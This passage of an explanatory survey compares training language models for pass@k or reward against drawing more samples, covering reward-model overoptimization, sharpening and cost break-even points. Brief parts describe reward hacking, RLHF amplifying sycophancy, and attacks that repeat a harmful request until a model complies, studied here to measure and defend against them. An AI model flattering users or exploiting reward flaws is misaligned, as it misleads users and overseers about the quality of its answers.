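| Qwen3-4B | KAPPO, k = 2 | 57.3% | 79.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | KAPPO, k = 4 | 57.2% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | PKPO, k = 4 | 57.9% | 78.7% | 89.2% |

KAPPO matched PKPO closely, but PKPO had only k samples per prompt in that comparison, its noisiest setting. Raising k from 2 to 4 changed little, and for Qwen3-4B it lowered the score at every number of tries.

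The trade-off is clearer between k = 1 and larger values. On AIME 2026, whose problems are newer than both models, training with k above 1 usually raised pass@1 less than k = 1 did, but gave better results when the models had more tries.

KAPPO drew 128,000 samples during training, while PKPO drew 256,000 at k = 2 and 512,000 at k = 4. KAPPO also drew 225,000 samples beforehand to estimate p, so a single run at k = 2 used more samples in total than PKPO. At k = 2, KAPPO therefore saves samples only if later runs on the same model and data reuse the initial ones. Generating those initial samples took only about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run.

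The estimates are least reliable for prompts the model rarely solves, which is also where they matter most. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a prompt on each attempt, there is a 74% chance that all 30 initial samples fail, and KAPPO then treats the prompt as if the model could never solve it.

### Graded tasks and varied answers

When answers get scores rather than a pass or fail, the corresponding target is max@k, the expected best score among k samples. Tang and colleagues' method gives credit only to the best answer in a group, and the credit equals its lead over the second best. For example, if three answers score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the last gets a credit of 0.3. If two answers tie for best, no answer gets credit.

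Training for max@k encourages the model to take risks. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a toy task in which the model chooses a target and samples land randomly around it. The reward rises as a sample gets closer to 1 but drops to zero beyond 1. The best target is safely below 1 when there is only one sample, but moves closer to 1 with more samples, because some can overshoot as long as one lands just short.

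Max@k doesn't directly reward variety, though variety often helps. *Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains for variety by using the separate parts of a score, such as the result of each unit test. The model writes three answers in a row, so that each can differ from the ones before. VPO then draws many random weightings of the parts, finds the best of the three answers under each weighting, and averages those best scores.

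For example, suppose a score has two parts. Two answers that each get 0.6 on both parts have a set reward of 0.6. If one answer gets 1 on the first part and 0 on the second, and the other gets 0 and 1, their set reward is 0.75, even though each answer averages 0.5.

Multi-RLVR, a 2026 method from Puri and colleagues, rewards distinct answers more directly. The model also writes several answers in a row, but they get a fixed score for correctness, and the whole set gets zero if any answer repeats. The table compares these methods on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and on mazes with items to collect and lava to avoid. Each score is the best among 3 or 30 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

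| Training | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.341 | 0.714 |
| GRPO | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| MaxRL | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.414 | 0.464 |
| Max@k | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.577 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.420 | 0.436 |
| VPO | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.512 | 0.593 |

Of the trained models, the one trained with VPO did best with 30 answers, though plain max@k training achieved most of the same gain over GRPO. On the mazes, training with every method improved the model's results with three answers but made them worse with 30.

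Multi-RLVR did worse than GRPO on MuSiQue, so avoiding repeats wasn't enough to improve results there. On a set of reasoning puzzles, its best of 30 attempts scored 0.267, above GRPO's 0.236 but below VPO's 0.279.

VPO also did worse than GRPO with a single try (pass@1) on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, but overtook it with more tries. VPO didn't help with general chat answers scored on five qualities, because the same answer nearly always scored highest on all five.

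Sometimes the user wants one outstanding solution to one problem, such as the fastest possible program for a fixed task. TTT-Discover (2026) trains the model while searching for that solution. The average quality of the attempts doesn't matter here, and training can't interfere with other prompts because there is only one problem. The resulting model may be of little use for anything else, so each new problem may need its own training run.

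### When pass@1 rises as well

Pass@k training can raise pass@1 when pass@1 training gets stuck. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which ask the solver to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The model solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during pass@1 training, and 84% during pass@8 training. Its pass@1 on new puzzles was 2.0% after pass@1 training and 26.7% after pass@8 training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding pass@1 scores were 3.3% and 29.7%.

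Adding a bonus for randomness instead gave Gemma a pass@1 of only 4.0%, so more varied sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. Pass@8 training probably helped because it puts up to eight times as much weight on rare successes.

The same weighting makes pass@8 training bad at raising p further on prompts the model already solves fairly often. Once a prompt reaches p = 0.5, its weight is only 0.06, while pass@1 training still gives it full weight. Walder and Karkhanis therefore tried training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1. The final model's pass@1 was as good as that of a model trained with k = 1 throughout, and its pass@k was higher for every larger k they tested.

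Training for the best of several attempts is less likely to improve pass@1 when ordinary training already works. Tang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points lower on the contest test problems than it did with ordinary policy gradient training. Barakat and colleagues started from a model that solved 70% of problems on the first try, and pass@8 training made it worse. The KAPPO models' pass@1 rose by 27 to 33 points from a low start, but on AIME 2026, training with k = 1 usually raised it more.

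## Training when no exact check of the answer exists

Essays, summaries and advice can't be checked exactly, as code can with unit tests. To get better answers to such prompts in fewer samples, developers have to replace the verifier with a less reliable score. Most use a reward model, and some use the model's own confidence in its answers. Training on either score makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those whose scores are too high.

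### How selection finds overrated answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

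Suppose the model gives A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. A single sample then has an average quality of 0.78. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.87, because it usually returns A instead of B. But best-of-n returns C whenever C appears in the batch. With 32 samples, that happens in about 28% of batches, and the average quality falls to 0.76, below that of a single sample. With 100 samples, it falls to 0.58.

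Training on this reward has the same problem. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the ideal trained model has an average quality of 0.88. With β = 0.002, it gives answer C almost every time and averages 0.40. The average reward rises as β falls, so developers who watch only the reward wouldn't notice the decline in quality.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that both best-of-N and training amplify a flaw if it is overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. One such flaw is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

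### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of many pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its score from the gold model.

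The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, their results fit

gold score under best-of-N = d(a − b × d),

gold score under reinforcement learning = d(a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. By 22,000 samples, a quarter of the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

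Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty barely changed the gold score at any given distance from the original model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

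More preference data raises the peak slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each reached. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For their smallest reward models, plain ln M fitted almost equally well, but it also implies steeply diminishing returns.

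The theory also suggests how hard to optimise. The useful KL divergence grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, and best-of-N has a divergence of about ln N − 1. With ten times as many comparisons, best-of-N should therefore keep improving up to roughly ten times as many samples.

Whether best-of-N gets worse with more samples depends on how the reward model's highest scores relate to true quality. With 64 samples, about half of the answers that best-of-N returns are in the top 1% of the model's answers, ranked by reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N can get worse with more samples only if true quality starts to fall somewhere as the reward rises. Suppose the reward is true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, best-of-N keeps improving, but if very large errors are common enough, the highest scores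 are eventually unrelated to quality and best-of-N drops back to the level of a random answer.

They tested this on existing sets of answers to maths, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Declines were rare, and all of them were in coding. In a separate maths test, one reward model worked well when it was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 points lower at 256.

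*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The results in *Whether or Where?* suggest that the fall often doesn't happen within the number of samples people use. It could still happen with more samples, since results from 32 answers are weak evidence about choosing the best of 10,000. Reinforcement learning can also move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-32 does, so a reward model that is safe for selection may still be unsafe for training.

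### Training builds in one judge

With best-of-N, the reward model is separate from the language model, so users who discover that the reward model overrates long answers can rescore their existing samples with a different one. Once developers have trained the language model on those scores, the preference for long answers is part of the language model, affects every sample, and takes more training to remove.

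Users can also choose among the answers partly at random, as soft best-of-N does, so that one overrated answer doesn't always win. In tests on robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this helped modestly and that no single setting worked best for every type of error.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, object to relying on one trained model for similar reasons. Training usually averages many people's preferences into a single reward, and the resulting model can't adapt to a particular user. It also has to compromise between prompts.

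An alternative, QAlign, starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It accepts or rejects the new version at random, with a higher reward making acceptance more likely, and repeats this many times. The distribution of the resulting answers approaches the one that KL-penalised training aims for. QAlign then takes a majority vote or, for open-ended prompts, picks the answer most similar to the others.

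More computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, while a larger N leads best-of-N to pick answers with ever higher rewards. Across five benchmarks, QAlign beat both best-of-N and a DPO-trained version of the same model that used majority voting with the same computation per question. QAlign's target still depends on the reward model, so it limits the damage from the reward model's errors without removing them.

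### Less variety after preference training

Preference training also makes a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts but gave much less varied answers to any one prompt.

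*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, the 2025 study that compared decoding methods, also found that DPO and similar training lowered the variation in scores between samples. That makes a single sample more dependable, but it reduces the benefit of picking the best of N samples.

Part of the cause may be the people who rate the answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer text that feels familiar, even when the alternatives are equally good. Familiar text is also text that the base model finds likely. Suppose the learned reward is

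true quality + c × ln(original probability),

where c measures the taste for familiarity. The ideal KL-penalised model then raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + c/β, on top of the usual adjustment for quality. With c = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the power is 4. If a model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, training shifts this to 84% and 16%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose changing the prompt instead of training further. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws from that list. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly. Much of the model's variety therefore seems to survive preference training, even though ordinary prompts rarely bring it out.

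### When people want different answers

Less variety matters most when people disagree about which answer is best. Suppose 60% of writers want blunt feedback on a draft and 40% want gentle feedback, and before training the language model gives each kind half the time. In the usual preference model, the chance that one answer beats another is 1/(1 + e^(−difference in reward)), so blunt feedback gets a reward 0.41 higher. After ideal training with β = 0.1, the language model gives blunt feedback 98% of the time.

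| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One sample suits the writer | 50% | 60% |
| At least one of two samples suits the writer | 75% | 61% |

This is like the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k, except that none of the answers is wrong. The best answer is a pair of answers, and a model trained towards a single winner rarely offers both. Stating the writer's preference in the prompt would also solve this problem, if the training data included such prompts.

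### InfAlign's correction for best-of-N

InfAlign, the method of Balashankar and colleagues, adjusts the reward when developers know that users will apply best-of-N. It works in three steps:

1. Replace each answer's reward with its quantile u among the original model's answers to the same prompt.
2. Transform u to suit the way users will select answers. For best-of-N, a steeply rising function such as e^(10u) works well.
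3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the transformed reward.

With a reward of e^(10u), where u is the answer's quantile, moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 55 times as much reward as moving it from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The model can therefore produce some poor samples and still score well if it also produces more excellent ones. BOND's log-quantile reward, meant for users who take only one sample, gives more for improving a poor answer than for improving a good one by the same number of percentiles.

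Balashankar and colleagues also designed a version for attacks in which someone repeats a harmful request until the model complies. In these attacks the worst of several answers matters, so the transformation mainly penalises bad answers. On dialogue tasks, the two versions improved win rates by up to 3–8% under the procedures they were designed for.

InfAlign corrects for how users select answers but not for mistakes in the reward model. The best-of-N version may amplify those mistakes, because it puts the most weight on the highest-scoring answers.

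### The model's own confidence as a reward

Some methods need no human ratings. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) score each whole answer by the logarithm of the probability the base model gives it. They call this score a self-reward, and they use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards answers that score higher.

Training a model on its own probabilities can help, even though it can't add information, because the most likely whole answer is hard to find. Suppose a model writes two-token answers and gives AB a probability of 0.44, BA 0.28 and BB 0.28. A decoder that always takes the most likely token starts with B, which has a total probability of 0.56, and so misses AB.

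The ideal sharpened model would always give the most likely whole answer. But raising that answer's probability above one half is enough, because a decoder that takes the most likely token at each step will then produce it.

The number of samples needed for training depends on how often the base model already gives its most likely answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

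1 / (probability of the most likely answer).

This is different from coverage meaning the share of prompts solved. If the probability is 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the rest, the coefficient is 55. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples the base model and reads its probabilities needs a total number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most likely of N samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit under extra assumptions.

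The requirement is very hard to meet for long answers. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 2 × 10^−14, so a model would practically never sample it twice. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse a relaxed target that accepts any answer almost as likely as the best one.

Huang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of maths, logic and science questions, choosing the most likely of 50 samples for each question. Compared with always taking the most likely next token, this raised accuracy in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and question set and lowered it in 18. It beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 in every combination. The method failed when the model was too weak for its confidence to be a useful sign of correctness, or when the model favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

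Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy rose by 19% on competition maths and 2% on school maths, relative to always taking the most likely token. These figures are probably optimistic, because they picked promising combinations and reported the best point in each training run.

### Power sampling and training towards the same target

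Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen a model without training it. They target the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales. With α = 2, the model in the two-token example gives AB 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also squares probabilities, but one token at a time, so the model starts with A only 38% of the time.

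Computing the power distribution exactly would mean adding up every possible answer. Power sampling approximates it by repeatedly rewriting the text from a random point and accepting or rejecting the new version, much as QAlign does, but with the model's own probabilities instead of a reward model. Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared the results with GRPO trained on competition maths. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

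| Method | MATH-500 | Codex programming problems | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of the GRPO-trained model on maths and beat it on programming, which wasn't part of that model's GRPO training. Its pass@k on MATH-500 was also higher for every k above 1. But lowering the temperature gave about three-quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH-500 without extra compute, while power sampling needed almost nine times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling.

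Training could remove that extra computation. Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that the power distribution is the exact solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward. If the KL penalty has weight β, the power is α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives α = 4. They used power sampling to answer 500 maths problems and fine-tuned the same model on the answers. On MATH-500, its accuracy with ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At low temperature it rose only about four points, from 68.3% to 72.2%, but this was enough to match power sampling's 71.4% with ordinary token-by-token generation.

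In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether the power distribution explains these gains. They found that power sampling doesn't reach this distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In practice it mostly keeps likely answers and discards the rest. To test the distribution itself, they used reinforcement learning to train models directly towards it, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4.

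| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Best-of-N by average log-probability | Trained towards the power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, science | 35.9% | 35.1% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 38.9% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, science | 29.1% | 29.4% | 28.7% | 29.2% |

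Training helped the Qwen model on both the maths and science tests, although on science it got only about 12 more of the 198 questions right than with low-temperature sampling. For the Phi model, training did no better than simple selection on maths and hardly changed the science score.

Training failed with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B because the model collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the power distribution favours short texts. Tomihari and Sato's models may have avoided this collapse because they were trained on the output of power sampling, which only approximates the power distribution.

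Talwar and colleagues also found that mild sharpening can help users who draw many samples. Training with α = 1.5 raised the Qwen model's pass@k at large k, while stronger sharpening lowered it.

### When the most likely answer is wrong

Sharpening makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with 0.4, and three other wrong answers with 0.1 each. For simplicity, assume each answer has only one wording.

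| Power α | Right answer | Leading wrong answer | Samples for a 95% chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 30% | 40% | 9 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 49% | 8 |
| 4 | 24% | 75% | 12 |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | 55 |

A little sharpening helps because it removes the unlikely wrong answers. Further sharpening concentrates probability on the most likely wrong answer, and the number of samples needed rises sharply. RLVR can also leave a model giving the same wrong answer almost every time, but its verifier gives that answer zero reward, whereas a confidence reward gives it the highest reward.

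Tomihari and Sato give an exact condition for this. As α increases, accuracy on a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the sharpened distribution. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy while correct answers tend to be more likely than incorrect ones, and lowers it once they tend to be less likely. As an extreme test, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random parameters. This produced answers with higher probability under the model, but the model still solved no problems.

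Sharpening can make the right answer unlikely even when the model gives it most of the time. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6, spread evenly over six wordings, and a wrong answer with probability 0.4, always in the same words. Sharpening with α = 4 lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to about 2%, because it acts on whole texts and the wrong text is four times as likely as any of the right ones. A majority vote over final answers would have chosen the right answer, so voting is a safer self-reward in this case. But voting works only for questions with short answers that can be compared, and it also fails when the most common final answer is wrong.

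## Choosing between more training and more sampling

Even training that works as intended can cost more than the samples it saves. Developers pay for training once but pay for sampling on every query, so the choice depends heavily on how many queries there will be.

### The break-even number of queries

The number of queries after which training has paid for itself is

training cost / saving per query.

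Suppose $50,000 of training lets a model reach the same success rate with 2 samples instead of 16, and each sample costs $0.01. Training then saves $0.14 per query and pays for itself after about 357,000 queries. A service that handles 10,000 queries a day would recover the training cost in 36 days, but a research group with only 1,000 problems to solve would not recover it.

Small changes to the example move the break-even point a long way:

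| Version of the example | Cost per query before training | Cost per query after training | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.16 | $0.02 | 357,000 |
| Checking each answer costs another $0.005 | $0.24 | $0.03 | 238,000 |
| Training makes answers three times as long | $0.16 | $0.06 | 500,000 |
| Training makes answers eight times as long | $0.16 | $0.16 | Never |
| The user stops at the first correct answer | $0.056 | $0.012 | 1,150,000 |

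The last row applies when the user has a verifier and draws samples one at a time. If each sample succeeds with probability p and the user gives up after n samples, the average number drawn is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p.

Drawing 16 samples with a per-sample success rate of p = 0.17, or two with p = 0.78, gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. If sampling stops at the first success, the average number of samples drawn is 5.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Stopping early therefore reduces the saving from training by more than two-thirds, from 14 samples to about 4.4.

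Long prompts also reduce the saving from drawing fewer samples, because the model can process the prompt once for all the samples. Brown and colleagues count the prompt only once when they estimate the computation for repeated sampling. Counted this way, with a 10,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, 16 samples take 18,000 tokens in total and 2 samples take 11,000, so drawing an eighth as many samples saves only 39% of the tokens.

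### The samples that training uses

Reinforcement learning has to draw many samples during training before it can reduce the number needed afterward. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations. Training on a token takes about 6N, according to *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026). Generating an answer and training on it therefore takes about four times as much computation as only generating it.

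The PKPO runs at k = 4 drew 512,000 samples and used about as much computation as generating 2 million ordinary answers. If training saves 14 answers per query, it takes about 146,000 queries to recover that computation. KAPPO's training used less computation, which would take about 53,000 queries to recover, including its initial samples. ALMA generated about 100 million answers, so recovering the computation for sampling alone would take over 7 million queries. These figures leave out failed runs, evaluation and staff time, and developers may have to repeat the training when they move to a new base model.

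### Why one answer is not a fixed amount of work

Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning often try an approach, check it and start again within a single answer. They do some of the search that would otherwise take several samples, so they may need fewer samples without using fewer tokens. In an AIME 2024 comparison in *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025), an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model reached its answer in 822 tokens, while a reasoning model used about 1,580 tokens on its first pass and then more to recheck its work.

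Searching within one answer can be much more efficient than starting over. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Separate attempts succeed once in 1,024 tries on average. A model that can recognise and redo a wrong step needs only about 20 step attempts. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain of thought can do as well as exponentially many short ones on some problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar advantage on tasks with many steps, where a majority vote using the same number of tokens did worse than one chain of thought from Gemma3 12B.

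On other tasks, much of the extra length seems unnecessary. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without its long reasoning stage. They skipped the stage by filling it with a sentence saying the thinking was finished. With about 700 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, a school maths competition, the model scored 51.3% without the reasoning stage and 28.9% with it. That limit favours short answers, because the model often has to answer before it has finished reasoning. With about 3,500 tokens, the model generally did better with the reasoning stage on a single try, but better without it when given two or more tries.

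### Trained and untrained models at equal token limits

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison under equal limits. It compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models, which could already reason at length. Each trained model and its starting model wrote eight answers per problem, with the same limit on answer length. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500.

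With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from changes in how often the models finished within the limit. To test whether this required training, Shan Yang picked problems where the trained model finished more often and scored higher, then gave the starting model 64,000 tokens to solve them. Yang used separate samples for picking problems and for scoring, so that lucky answers wouldn't inflate the gap.

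| Limit used to pick the problems | Starting model at that limit | Trained model at that limit | Starting model with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 44% | 68% | 80% |
| 8,000 tokens | 38% | 65% | 59% |

A user who can allow longer answers could therefore get most of this gain without training. When the starting model already had enough room, training still made finished answers more reliable, which added an average of 3.2 points to pass@1 on physics across 16 comparisons. Problems that only the trained model could solve contributed at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Two models with the same limit may still use very different amounts of it, though.

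Counting tokens can also reveal alternatives that use less compute. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) starts a base model's answer with a short phrase that leads it to reason. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B without the phrase needed a majority vote over nine samples, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one answer with the phrase. Olmo-3-32B needed four samples and 3.6 times as many tokens. The phrase alone matched reinforcement learning on some models, so it is worth trying before training.

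*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on MATH-500, counting samples rather than tokens. Both versions had the same decoding settings and number of samples. With up to four samples each, the untrained version did not match the trained one in any of 24 settings. It matched or beat the trained version in 2 settings with eight samples and in 13 with sixteen.

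Their fitted rule for the number of samples the untrained model needs is

untrained samples = α × (trained samples)^β,

with β = 0.6 for this test. If α were 4, one trained sample would be worth four untrained ones, but 16 would be worth only 21. Training would then save proportionally less for users who already draw many samples. The rule is weak evidence for this, however. Across four benchmarks, it predicted the trained model's scores with an average error of 3.4 points. Simply using the untrained model's score when it always takes the most likely token gave an error of 3.7, and chance could explain the difference.

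How the untrained model samples also matters. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Qwen3-4B never caught up with its trained version on AIME 2025 when it drew more samples at one temperature. When it spread its samples over several temperatures, it solved as many problems as the trained version, and each model left three unsolved.

More elaborate sampling can beat training even when the user gets only one final answer. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs several versions of power sampling at once, some sharper than others, and lets them exchange answers. With this method and no further training, Qwen3-8B scored 78.3% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 74.0% after GRPO. On programming problems, it scored 58.4%, compared with 54.1%. Running four versions took about twice as long as running one, but even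 ordinary power sampling uses many times the tokens of a normal answer on every query.

Published scores are a poor basis for these comparisons unless the models were tested the same way. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested public models under standard conditions. One small model, STILL-3-1.5B, had a published AIME 2024 score about eight points higher than its retest score. Differences in prompts and in how evaluators average samples can account for such gaps, which are as large as many of the gains from training.

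### Training compute against inference compute

Researchers studied this tradeoff before today's reasoning models existed. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs to play Hex. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. Snell and colleagues (2024) compared giving a small language model more inference compute with using a larger model. With the same total compute, the small model could beat one 14 times its size on problems it sometimes solved. Extra inference worked less well on the hardest problems.

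Brown and colleagues found a similar advantage for cheap models in 2024. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite software issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. On programming contests, however, the larger Llama 3 model was almost always more cost-effective than the smaller one.

More recent work includes pretraining in the calculation. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose the model size N, the number of training tokens D and the number of samples k together. They set one limit on training, which takes 6ND operations, and another on inference, which takes 2Nk operations per token. One sample from a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes as much computation as 70 samples of the same length from a 1-billion-parameter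 model.

When the formulas were fitted to 106 models, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. This remained true after fine-tuning. All 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result for large models is an extrapolation.

Training and sampling can also reinforce each other. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) modelled results on the Codex programming problems as

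log(−log pass@k) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k,

where C is training compute and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term lets the benefit of extra samples depend on training, and it was greater for models with more training compute. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar effect in a simple mathematical model, where it shifts the best budget towards more training until the effect levels off. These results don't carry over directly to RLVR, which often makes samples more alike and so reduces the benefit of drawing more.

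### Parallel attempts in current systems

Leading models still gain from repeated attempts on some tasks. On the CWE-bench security tests, four attempts added about 9 points to GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt score and 12 to Claude Opus 5.5's. Other tasks leave almost no room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, so extra attempts could add at most two points.

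Some providers charge directly for the extra computation. A price comparison by the software vendor CodingFleet describes GPT-5.5 Pro as using parallel computation and lists its price per token as six times that of GPT-5.5. A buyer with a verifier could compare GPT-5.5 Pro with six separate attempts by GPT-5.5.

Users can also vary how much work a model does for one answer. *Behold Mythos!* lists five levels of reasoning effort for Claude Fable 5, as well as subagents that work in parallel. Subagents may divide a job rather than repeat it, so they aren't necessarily repeated sampling. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 led other frontier models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks, even at medium effort. A cheaper setting can therefore be enough, and buyers should test several before comparing costs.

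At current prices, repeated sampling from a leading model quickly becomes expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens (The Next Web, 2026), so a 20,000-token answer costs $1. If each sample in the invented example cost $1, the $50,000 of training would pay for itself after about 3,600 queries. However, training a model of that size would probably cost far more than $50,000.

### Matching the choice to the task

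Training suits routine questions that arrive in large numbers, because the compute used for training is spread over many queries and practice on some questions is likely to help with others. Sampling usually makes more sense for a single hard problem, such as an open conjecture, because the user can stop at the first success and there may be no similar problems to train on.

Sampling is also more attractive when a verifier is available at the time of use, because the verifier can pick out the right answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which extra sampling beats extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. The case for training is probably strongest when a verifier is available during training but not afterwards. Competition maths is an example, since developers have the answers to old problems but users don't have the answers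 to new ones.

Delay matters as well as cost. Drawing samples in parallel is faster than drawing them one at a time, but it uses more tokens and so costs more. For formal proofs, where a checker can pick out a correct answer, Ma and colleagues found that short answers drawn in parallel beat long reasoning with a seventh of the delay and as little as a quarter of the tokens. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that starts several answers at once, stops when the first few finish, and takes a vote among those. Voting among the first three was up to 33% faster than an ordinary majority vote. Users who need an immediate answer from a single sample will usually be better off with the trained model.

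Users who need rare answers should keep the base model, since RLVR can put a few of them practically out of reach.

### Mixed policies

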